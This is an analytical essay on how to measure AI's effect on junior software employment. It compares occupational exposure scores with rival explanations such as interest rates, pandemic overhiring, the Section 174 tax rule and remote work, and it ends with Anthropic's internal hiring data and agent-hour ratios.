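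Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, therefore scored every occupation separately for four stages of AI. They first split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering documents, calculating taxable income and authorising the return, and AI may be much better at some of these than others. Three language models then rated each subtask at each stage in three ways:

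- *A*, the percentage of the time that AI could save;
- *B*, whether AI could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person;
- *C*, whether a person keeps an advantage, for example because the work requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement.

After averaging over subtasks, with *B* and *C* as percentages, the exposure of a task is

(*A* + *B* + 100 − *C*) / 3.

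If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 30% of it, the task would score (60 + 40 + (100 − 30)) / 3, or about 57.

| Stage of AI | In wide use at work from | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | | 12 |
| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | January 2025 | 36 |
| Agents | January 2026 | 45 |

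From the first stage to the last, exposure rose by 64.7 points for computer programmers, more than for any other occupation, and by 57.1 points for software developers. Agents account for only about 11 points of each rise. That seems low, given how much more of a coding task an agent can do alone. It is also the least certain part of the estimate, because the three models' ratings differed most on how much agents add.

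Updating the score ranks occupations about as well as keeping it fixed. Across 141 occupations, the rise in the new score correlates at 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI, compared with 0.73 for a version of the 2023 Eloundou score that gives full weight to extra software. A fixed score is good enough for choosing which occupations to compare, but it cannot show whether employment fell as AI got better at the work, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

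Using the CPS, Dominski and colleagues found that between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each extra standard deviation (12 points) of exposure growth. When they used each quarter's exposure instead, the decline was about 3.5% before 2025 and 4.4% from then on, a difference well within the margin of error. Three-year comparisons ending in 2026 show much larger declines than those ending in 2025, but only two quarters of data cover the agent stage, so it is too early to say that agents sped up the decline.

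The pattern across occupations complicates the use of programmer employment as an indicator. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest average rise in exposure, at 53 points, but account for only 2% of the estimated decline among young workers. Office and administrative support accounts for 42%, and customer service alone makes up about a quarter of the total decline. If more exposure always meant fewer young workers, technical occupations should have contributed much more.

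One possible reason is that demand for software responds more to lower costs than demand for answering customers' complaints does. Another is that the CPS includes very few young programmers, so its estimate for them is imprecise. Workers aged 26 to 29 also count as young here, and their employment has fallen less than that of the youngest developers in the payroll data. The CPS result is a good reason not to assume that a 10-point rise in exposure reduces employment by the same percentage in every occupation, but it does not refute the payroll figures for developers.

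### From ordinary programmers to AI labs

O\*NET's nearest match for a researcher at an AI lab is "computer and information research scientists". Epoch AI argues that the tasks listed for this occupation are too broad to track the automation of AI research. The first task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover both fixing a program that crashes and inventing a new way to train a model. AI might fix the program without help but contribute little to inventing the training method, and a single rating for the task would hide that difference.

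In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed its own list of more than sixty tasks, which covers only AI research. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the list's six categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" category covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Epoch AI listed two parts of a task separately when it thought AI might automate them at very different times.

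Epoch AI then rated each task on its scale from 0 to 5. A 1 means AI is occasionally convenient, and a 2 means it speeds up parts of a task that a person still directs. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task, and a 4 means it does most of the task under supervision. Unlike the Eloundou score, a rating on this scale can still rise after AI has halved the time a task takes.

The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the list of tasks comes from a literature review and brainstorming. Some tasks may disappear without being automated. For example, researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share results another way. Nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before takeoff begins. Averaging the ratings would also treat every step as equal, although the step from 4 to 5 removes the supervisor and the step from 0 to 1 changes almost nothing.

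Scores for ordinary occupations could still be useful evidence about the coding part of AI research. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected AI to take over coding first, and coding is also the part of a lab engineer's work that is most like a junior developer's.

AI can save much more time on a task inside a lab than outside one. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The Eloundou score would miss this difference because it would be 1 whether AI halved the time or cut it by three-quarters. Anthropic staff may report larger savings partly because they do different tasks or are more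 enthusiastic about AI. Even so, a score based on ordinary workplaces probably understates how much coding AI has taken over in the labs.

The jobs of junior developers and AI lab engineers may also grow less alike. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. As lab engineers spend less time on implementation, an ordinary junior developer's exposure to AI becomes a worse guide to a lab engineer's.

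### A worked comparison

The table below compares a junior developer at an ordinary firm with a research engineer at an AI lab. The shares of working time are invented for illustration, as are the ratings, which use Epoch AI's scale.

| Task | Rating | Junior developer's time | Lab engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code to a clear specification | 4 | 40% | 25% |
| Test code and fix bugs | 4 | 30% | 20% |
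| Launch and monitor training runs | 3 | 0% | 20% |
| Analyse results | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| Decide what to build or try | 2 | 5% | 15% |
| Meet users or colleagues | 1 | 20% | 5% |

Weighting the ratings by share of time and dividing their average by 5 gives an average exposure of 0.65 for the junior developer and 0.64 for the lab engineer. By this measure, AI has automated the two jobs almost equally.

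Other ways of scoring the same table give different answers. Tasks rated 4 or more take up 70% of the junior's time but only 45% of the lab engineer's, so the junior looks easier to replace. A rule like the Eloundou one, which counts a task as exposed if AI at least halves the time it takes, reverses the order. If that holds for every task rated 3 or more, 75% of the junior's time is exposed and 80% of the lab engineer's. A forecaster should choose the rule before looking at the result. For replacing juniors, the most relevant measure is the share of time spent on tasks rated 4 or more.

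Both jobs include writing and testing code. If AI gets better at these tasks and both ratings rise to 5, average exposure rises to 0.79 for the junior and 0.73 for the lab engineer. Junior hiring outside the labs could then provide some information about the labs themselves.

The lab engineer's and the junior's scores diverge when AI improves at research. If the ratings for monitoring training runs and analysing results rise from 3 to 4 and everything else stays the same, the lab engineer's share of time on tasks rated 4 or more rises from 45% to 80%, while the junior's rises only from 70% to 75%. Automated AI research would have advanced a long way, but an ordinary firm would have little new reason to hire fewer juniors.

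Automation also changes the weights. Suppose a junior spends 70 of every 100 working hours coding, and AI cuts that coding time by 90%. Coding would then take 7 hours beside 30 hours of other work, so its share of working time would fall from 70% to 19%. With these new weights, the junior's average exposure would fall from 0.65 to 0.39, even though AI had not become worse at any task. Anyone who tracks exposure over time should therefore keep the weights from a date before agents arrived, and record new tasks, such as reviewing an agent's code, separately.

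## Separating AI from interest rates, overhiring and other causes

Several things besides AI changed for young American programmers after 2021. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms ended a hiring boom, a tax change made software development more expensive, and remote work had become normal. These changes affected many of the same jobs as AI, so their effects are hard to separate from AI's, but they should produce somewhat different patterns.

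| Cause | When junior hiring should weaken | Where the fall should be largest | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022 | Firms that rely on investors or loans | Recovery as rates fall |
| Correction of overhiring | From 2022 | Firms that grew most in the boom | Return to the old level |
| Section 174 tax rule | From 2022 | US software firms short of cash | Recovery from 2025 |
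| Remote work | From 2020 | Jobs that people can do from home | No recovery while remote work lasts |
| Offshoring | Gradually | Jobs that people can do from abroad | Matching growth abroad |
| Disrupted schooling | From 2020 | Jobs for graduates | Recovery as later classes graduate |
| AI doing junior work | Mostly after 2023 | Tasks that AI automates | Further decline as AI improves |

### The decline before ChatGPT

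A pre-trend is a difference between groups that began developing before the supposed cause arrived. Several studies find one in entry-level software employment, so something other than ChatGPT started the decline.

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analysed 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that employers could have reorganised so fast, because almost half of the fall in employment among young software and customer service workers in the ADP payroll data had happened by June 2023. Other companies had only been able to build on ChatGPT's model since that March, and the version with security guarantees for businesses came out in August.

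Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, finds that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind others before 2022. The gap stopped widening after 2023, although AI was improving quickly.

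*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. People in exposed occupations normally claim much less often than people in unexposed ones, such as construction workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster. California and Washington, where many technology firms are based, were among the few states where the risk for computer workers rose after the release.

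Unemployment claims data are a poor test of entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT was released, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting a smaller share of well-paid jobs, so the weakness was not specific to work that AI can do.

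An earlier AI tool is unlikely to have started the decline. GitHub's Copilot, which completes lines of code, became publicly available in June 2022, after job advertisements had peaked. It was also no use to the office clerks and lawyers whose prospects worsened at about the same time.

The advertisements also raise doubts about whether juniors suffered most. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that junior and senior advertisements in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as does Liberty Street Economics. Westby and colleagues found a 15% relative fall in junior vacancies in the same supplier's data, but they covered only software developers and defined juniors by the experience employers asked for. The other two studies cover all exposed occupations and use the supplier's seniority labels. Juniors may therefore have fared worse in software than in exposed work generally, or employers may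 have started asking for more experience.

A pre-trend is strong evidence about how the decline began but much weaker evidence about why it continued. For example, interest rates could have reduced hiring in 2022, and AI could have kept it low from 2024.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make investors less willing to pay for software that earns money only years later, so firms want fewer programmers at every level. Higher rates also make juniors in particular a worse investment. Suppose a firm loses $60,000 on a junior in the first year and gains $33,000 in each of the next two. Discounted at 3% a year, the hire is worth about $3,100 to the firm, but at 8% the firm loses about $1,200.

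Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that AI exposure partly measures sensitivity to the economy. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Job advertisements also fell more for exposed occupations than for others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. A general hiring freeze in such industries would shrink the youngest age group most, even if employers treated all ages alike.

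Frank and colleagues tested the role of interest rates by letting the relationship between exposure and unemployment risk vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Adding separate terms for the period after ChatGPT's release then explained almost none of the remaining variation. Without the interest rate in the model, the same terms had looked large and highly significant. But the data contain only one big cycle of rate rises, so anything else that began in 2022 and lasted a few years would also have moved with the policy rate.

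Hong-Yi TuYe, an economist who studied the question as a doctoral candidate at MIT, followed more than 3,000 start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator from 2015 to 2025 and compared how fast they hired after raising money. Those funded after ChatGPT's release hired roughly 10% fewer junior engineers, while senior engineering hiring barely changed. TuYe then repeated the comparison with 26 different cutoff dates, one quarter apart. The drop in junior hiring grew as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, levelled off in early 2023 and began to reverse after the increases stopped in the middle of that year. If ChatGPT were the cause, the drop should have appeared at its release and grown as AI improved.

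This is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that start-ups whose work was more exposed to AI cut employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior and implementation roles. The interest-rate cycle could easily explain such a quick response. However, start-ups depend on investors' money far more than banks or retailers do, so TuYe's result probably overstates how much interest rates matter for junior programmers elsewhere. Most of the period also predates capable coding agents.

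Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression to compare employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. To address the rival explanations, they add controls that adjust for other differences between the occupations.

| Controls | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
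| Interest-rate exposure | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Suitability for remote work | −0.173 | −0.25 to −0.09 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work advertisements | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

An estimate of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, which seems to decisively answer Iscenko and Curto Millet.

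*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adjusts for interest rates using a weak measure of each occupation's exposure to them. The measure comes from an earlier study of how employment in different occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and it mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods. Construction workers, for example, score high because people build less when borrowing is expensive. The measure may miss how the rate rises of 2022 reduced investment in software. The paper acknowledges that the measure also distinguishes fewer occupations than the AI score does and doesn't treat young workers separately. By this measure, AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. If that is wrong for software jobs, adjusting for the measure can't remove the effect of rates on programmers.

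Comparing jobs within the same firm is a better way to separate AI from interest rates. If higher rates make a company hire fewer people in every occupation, comparing its exposed jobs with its other jobs in the same month removes the effect. With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in employment in the most exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024 and grew to about 16% by October 2025. They concluded that causes other than AI were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline, and that several factors contributed to the steep fall in employment among young software developers.

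A decline that starts in 2024 fits AI much better than one that starts in 2022, because by 2024 companies had had time to adopt better tools. The evidence still has two weaknesses. The August 2026 edition of the study reports that the within-firm estimates are more sensitive than the others to how the researchers process the data. And a company that responds to higher interest rates by cancelling software projects, while still hiring nurses or drivers, would show the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

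### Pandemic overhiring

Demand for online services grew quickly during the pandemic while borrowing was cheap, and technology firms hired ahead of their needs. According to Frank and colleagues, job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A firm with too many programmers can cut back most easily by not recruiting the next class of graduates.

Pandemic overhiring doesn't fully explain the decline, because reversing it should only have returned employment to its earlier level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. This relative employment rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The fall had erased the pandemic rise by November 2022, and relative employment is now about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

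This is good evidence against a simple rebound across exposed occupations, but it is less informative about software. The relative peak came in mid-2020, when the pandemic had cut the least exposed jobs most and office workers had largely kept theirs. The software hiring boom peaked almost two years later, so the 13 points don't measure how many programmers technology firms overhired.

Overhiring can also push employment among young workers below its old level years later. Suppose firms normally hire 100 programmers a year at age 22, and each leaves the 22-to-25 age group on turning 26. Firms hire 150 in 2021, only 50 in 2022 to compensate, and 100 a year after that.

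| Year | Hired at 22 | Employed aged 22–25 at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 400 |
| 2021 | 150 | 450 |
| 2022 | 50 | 400 |
| 2023 | 100 | 400 |
| 2024 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 100 | 350 |
| 2026 | 100 | 400 |

In 2025 the large class of 2021 turns 26, and employment drops to 12.5% below normal although hiring has been normal for three years. A forecaster who saw only the last column might blame coding agents, which were spreading then.

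An echo of this kind should fade during 2026 or soon after, once the people hired in the boom have left the age group. The gap in the Stanford study was still widening in June 2026. The study also finds that hiring rates themselves fell further for young workers in exposed jobs, and an echo could occur without that fall. The echo is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline, but it could exaggerate the recent part among developers.

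### Section 174

Section 174 of the US tax code covers spending on research, including software development. Through 2021, a firm could deduct the whole cost in the year it spent the money. A 2017 law required firms to spread the deduction over five years starting with the 2022 tax year, or over fifteen for research done abroad.

Suppose a small software firm earns $1 million, pays its US developers $1 million and makes no profit. Under the old rule, it would have owed no tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only 10% of the salaries in the first year, because the law treated the spending as if it happened midway through the year. The firm would have $900,000 of taxable income and, at the federal rate of 21%, would owe $189,000.

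The shock fades for a firm with steady spending because deductions from earlier years accumulate. The firm can deduct $300,000 in the second year, $500,000 in the third, and the full $1 million by the sixth. The remaining cost comes from waiting for each deduction. That cost is 1.5% of a developer's salary at a discount rate of 3% and about 3.6% at a rate of 8%, so higher interest rates more than doubled the cost of the tax rule.

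Frank and colleagues list Section 174 as a possible cause of the decline but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The timing of Section 174 fits the start of the decline well, but it doesn't explain well why juniors did worse than seniors, because it raised the cost of both in proportion to their pay. However, a firm short of cash may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Section 174 also can't explain falls in other countries. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that the junior share of new hires fell to about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

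Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax rule cannot have caused their main result, because the result holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This is a fair argument for bookkeepers and customer service staff, but not for programmers, whom the rule affected most.

Congress reversed most of the Section 174 change in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Starting with the 2025 tax year, firms can again deduct domestic research spending immediately, and they can deduct any remaining domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 within two years. They must still spread deductions for research abroad over fifteen years. If Section 174 had been holding back junior hiring, that hiring should have begun to recover in late 2025 or 2026.

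### Remote work

Juniors need supervision and learn much of their job from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. Lambert and Schindler build this into a model of hiring. In simplified form, the value of a junior to a firm is

*V* = (*c* − *w* + *λS*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*),

where *c* is the junior's yearly output minus the cost of the senior time spent on supervision, *w* is the wage, *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *S* is the value of a senior, *r* is the discount rate and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave.

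Suppose a junior contributes $10,000 a year more than their wage, a senior is worth $200,000, *λ* is 0.25, *r* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.2. The junior is then worth $120,000. If remote work cuts the yearly contribution to $5,000 and *λ* to 0.2, the junior's value drops to $100,000, and the firm hires fewer juniors even though none of their work has been automated.

Lambert and Schindler cite direct evidence of this mechanism among programmers. In that research, engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and the code of younger and newer engineers improved most.

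Their own study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the four countries between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that are exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two scores. Taken separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either score predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers include both scores, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks, often until it is indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

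*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment data, estimating that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. In jobs that can be done remotely, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point after the pandemic, while older graduates' fell slightly (Michigan Public, *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds*, 2026). The New York Fed reports that in other jobs, young graduates' relative unemployment rose in 2020 but soon returned to normal. AI exposure did not explain the gap between young and older graduates' unemployment in 2022 to 2024.

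The Stanford team's estimates, by contrast, fall only slightly when the team controls for remote work. The team also ran its own version of Lambert and Schindler's regression on payroll records, and the results favoured AI as the explanation.

Jobs that score high on either AI exposure or remote work, but not both, are the most useful for separating the two causes. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Among jobs like these, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find that young workers' employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher, and remote work can't be the reason. But software developers rank near the top on both measures, so comparing occupations can't show which of the two has reduced their hiring.

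Timing helps a little in separating the effect of remote work from that of AI. Remote work spread in 2020, so it should have reduced junior hiring before ChatGPT's release, as the unemployment data suggest it did. It is a harder fit for the gap's continued widening in 2025 and 2026, unless firms took several years to learn that remote juniors were not working out.

Remote work and AI adoption may also be connected. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic separated routine office tasks from the rest of the job and put them in a form that machines could read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect.

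### Offshoring and visas

An employer that has learned to manage programmers remotely can hire them in a cheaper country. This would reduce junior employment in the United States without reducing the number of people who do junior work. Offshoring should mainly affect jobs that people can do remotely, so the decline among tellers and receptionists suggests that offshoring doesn't fully explain the decline in exposed jobs. It remains a plausible explanation for software, although the fifteen-year rule for research abroad discourages offshoring by making foreign developers more expensive for tax purposes. The best test would be whether the same companies hired more juniors abroad as they hired fewer at home, but US payroll records can't show this.

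Work visas are a less likely cause. American payrolls include young workers on H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, so replacing a citizen with a visa holder doesn't change the number of jobs. The yearly limit on new H-1B visas for most private employers stayed at 85,000 throughout the period. Tighter rules could reduce the number of young programmers by shrinking the supply of applicants, but the government announced its $100,000 fee for many new applications in September 2025, too late to explain the earlier decline.

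### Disrupted schooling

Students who learned less during the pandemic may be less attractive to employers. Someone who graduated at 22 in 2026 was 16 in 2020, so the disruption could still be affecting new graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of each occupation's workers who have a degree. This is the only single control that greatly changes the estimate, roughly halving it from −0.179 to −0.091. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to −0.080, which is no longer statistically significant. The interval runs from −0.19 to +0.03, so the result is consistent with both no effect and the original estimate.

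The regression is imprecise because exposure and education are so closely correlated. At most 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have a degree, so the data contain no graduate profession with very low exposure to compare with software development.

It is also unclear whether the estimate should control for education. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But AI may replace graduates because it has learned what universities teach, such as programming languages and accounting rules. The share of workers with degrees would then partly measure how much of the work AI can do, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect being measured, so the larger estimate would be better. The Stanford team treats the two estimates as the ends of a range. In a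 second sample, of firms observed since 2021, the range is wider, from −0.193 to −0.059.

The evidence that AI reduced employment is stronger for some kinds of job than for others. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, a difference that bad schooling among graduates can't explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. Most software developers have degrees, so part of their decline may be due to a general problem for young graduates.

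Frank and colleagues offer some evidence on whether AI has made university knowledge less valuable. They used course descriptions to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this education found jobs faster, but the effects are very small and the course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier. The researchers also found that the extra starting pay in occupations exposed to AI shrank by about 70% after the release, which fits a fall in demand for graduates who do such work.

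### More computer science graduates

The number of US bachelor's degrees in computing more than doubled in the decade to 2023. More graduates make it harder for each one to find a job, but they should not reduce the number of employed young programmers. Suppose employers offer 100,000 starting jobs a year. If the number of graduates looking for one rises from 105,000 to 125,000, the share without a job rises from about 5% to 20%, but employment stays the same.

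Growth in the number of graduates can explain high unemployment among them, and news stories about hundreds of unanswered applications, but not the fall in employment in the payroll data. It should even have raised employment somewhat by holding down starting pay. A forecaster should therefore give graduate unemployment less weight than counts of jobs or hires.

### What happened after 2001 and 2008

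Young workers usually suffer most when employers stop hiring. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the recent decline differs from earlier ones. They used government records on employment by industry, and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44. Their measure is

(young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other),

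where each term is the change in the logarithm of employment, and "exposed" means the fifth of industries whose jobs are most exposed to today's AI.

| Change in log employment | After 2001 | After 2008 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
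| Relative decline of the young | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

Young workers in exposed industries lost about 15% relative to the comparison groups after 2001, 18% after 2008 and 16% recently. (The recent estimate, −0.178, matches the Stanford estimate only by coincidence, since the Stanford estimate compares occupations instead of industries.) Generative AI did not exist in the earlier periods, so a relative decline of this size does not prove that AI caused it. A forecaster could easily mistake a decline among young, exposed workers for an effect of AI, when a recession can produce the same pattern.

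After 2001 and 2008, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment seems to have grown slightly, although the estimate is imprecise. The relative decline for young workers is as large as in a recession, but there has been no recession. AI that replaces beginners and helps experienced staff would produce this pattern, but so would remote work, or employers who stop hiring but keep their existing staff.

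Meng and Chen also found that the recent decline is far outside the range for periods without a recession. But when they randomly reassigned AI exposure among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result as large as the actual one about 12% of the time. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect what happened in sectors such as information and professional services rather than AI exposure itself. They also tried to test the effect of interest rates, but their measure was too weak to rule it out.

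### Looking within software

That the Stanford result survives without computer occupations reveals nothing about why programmers' employment fell, because leaving them out removes the evidence about them.

Suppose that programmers are 10% of young workers in exposed jobs, and that their employment has fallen by 22% while the other young workers' has fallen by 19%. The average fall is 19.3% with programmers and 19% without them. These numbers would be the same whether coding agents, interest rates or Section 174 had caused the 22%. AI might have replaced customer service staff while the tax rule reduced programming jobs, or the other way round.

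Better evidence comes from comparing software employers that adopted AI at different times. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, using the dates when their contracts came up for review. Technical hiring began to fall in the third and fourth quarters after adoption, as firms handed out licences. If firms had simply reset their budgets on the review date, hiring would have fallen immediately.

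Two further checks make other causes less likely. Review dates before Copilot's business launch in 2023 had no effect on technical hiring. Firms did not hire fewer accountants after adopting Copilot, so a company-wide freeze was probably not responsible. Accountants are a good comparison because they are also exposed to general AI tools and to slumps in office hiring.

This is some of the best evidence that AI itself has reduced demand for programmers, because interest rates and tax rules changed for all firms at once, not on the date of each firm's contract review. It leaves the effect on juniors uncertain. Meng and Chen cite another study in which firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. But Copilot began as an assistant, and agents may affect junior hiring differently.

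### After rates fell and the tax rule changed

The temporary causes have since weakened, so 2025 and 2026 are the most informative years so far. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and had lowered its target from about 5.4% to about 3.6% by the end of 2025. Firms regained the immediate deduction for domestic software development for the 2025 tax year. If high interest rates and the loss of the deduction had been the main causes, junior employment should have started to recover.

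In the payroll data, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers widened from an average of about 13 percentage points for 2022 to 2024 to about 20 points by mid-2026. Government data also show a larger effect in the later period. Meng and Chen find that in industry records, the relative decline of young workers in exposed jobs was about 7% from early 2023 to mid-2025 and 14% in the second half of 2025. In the national household survey, it was about 2% up to June 2025, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 12% from then until September 2026.

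The household survey result is fragile, shrinking from 12% to 2% when the researchers give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. The number of young people in exposed jobs also hardly changed in that survey, so the 12% relative decline comes from faster growth elsewhere. Still, in three sources the relative decline grew after rates had begun to fall, the opposite of what the interest-rate explanation predicts.

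Software job postings recovered somewhat, but mostly for senior roles. Lower interest rates and the tax change may have revived demand for programmers while something else held down demand for beginners.

This does not prove that the other cause is AI. Interest rates were still far above the near-zero level of 2021, so a firm that had hired juniors only because borrowing cost almost nothing had no reason to start again. Employment also lags behind hiring. Employers in general were hiring and dismissing few people, which hurts anyone who does not yet have a job. Brynjolfsson was careful about the cause when he discussed the mid-2026 figures with Fortune, saying, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

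Remote work is the main rival explanation that time has not weakened. It has lasted, so if it caused the fall in junior hiring, we would not expect a recovery. Separating its effect on software hiring from AI's would require data on employers that changed one but not the other. If firms that brought their programmers back to the office resumed hiring juniors while still using coding agents, remote work would be the better explanation. If those firms did not resume hiring juniors, the case for AI would be much stronger.

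## Checking the signal against hiring inside AI labs

Several rival explanations for the fall in junior hiring fit AI labs poorly. Anthropic tripled in size in the year before it published a study of its own workforce in October 2026, so a shortage of money can hardly explain why juniors made up a smaller share of its hires. Its engineers also get new models before outside customers do, so if AI agents reduce the need for junior programmers, the effect should appear early at Anthropic.

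### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers and colleagues used Anthropic's employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' score cards, and interviewed 17 employees. In *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary, 박정환 (2026) points out that Anthropic released charts and totals without the underlying data. Without that data, nobody outside the company can reproduce the results.

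Juniors, whom the study defines by job grade, became much rarer in the company's technical departments:

| Juniors as a share of | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Technical staff | 21% | 14% |

By June 2026 only 6% of technical job postings were for juniors, so juniors' share of technical hires could fall further. In non-technical departments, juniors made up 26% of hires and 25% of staff, and neither share had changed much.

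Most of the change in hiring policy came late in this period. Junior postings have fallen particularly sharply since December 2025, according to the extracts in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began saying they needed fewer juniors because they could hand more of their coding and bug-hunting to Claude. One employee said Claude had helped performance engineers so much that the kind of person the team was looking for changed practically overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had made hiring at lower grades less of a priority.

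In a survey that month, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This is direct evidence of their reasons, which payroll data can't provide. But the managers who said this may not have meant junior hires. They may also have meant less than planned, which could still be more than last year.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has given a similar explanation. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work. The headline is exaggerated, since Anthropic still hires some juniors.

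### Agent hours and output

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1.

The ratios are less dramatic than they sound. Wilmers and colleagues add up the time of agents working in parallel, so three agents running for an hour count as three hours, as 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes and assume that each employee works 40 hours a week. A ratio of 19 to 1 therefore means 760 agent hours a week for each researcher, the equivalent of four or five agents running day and night.

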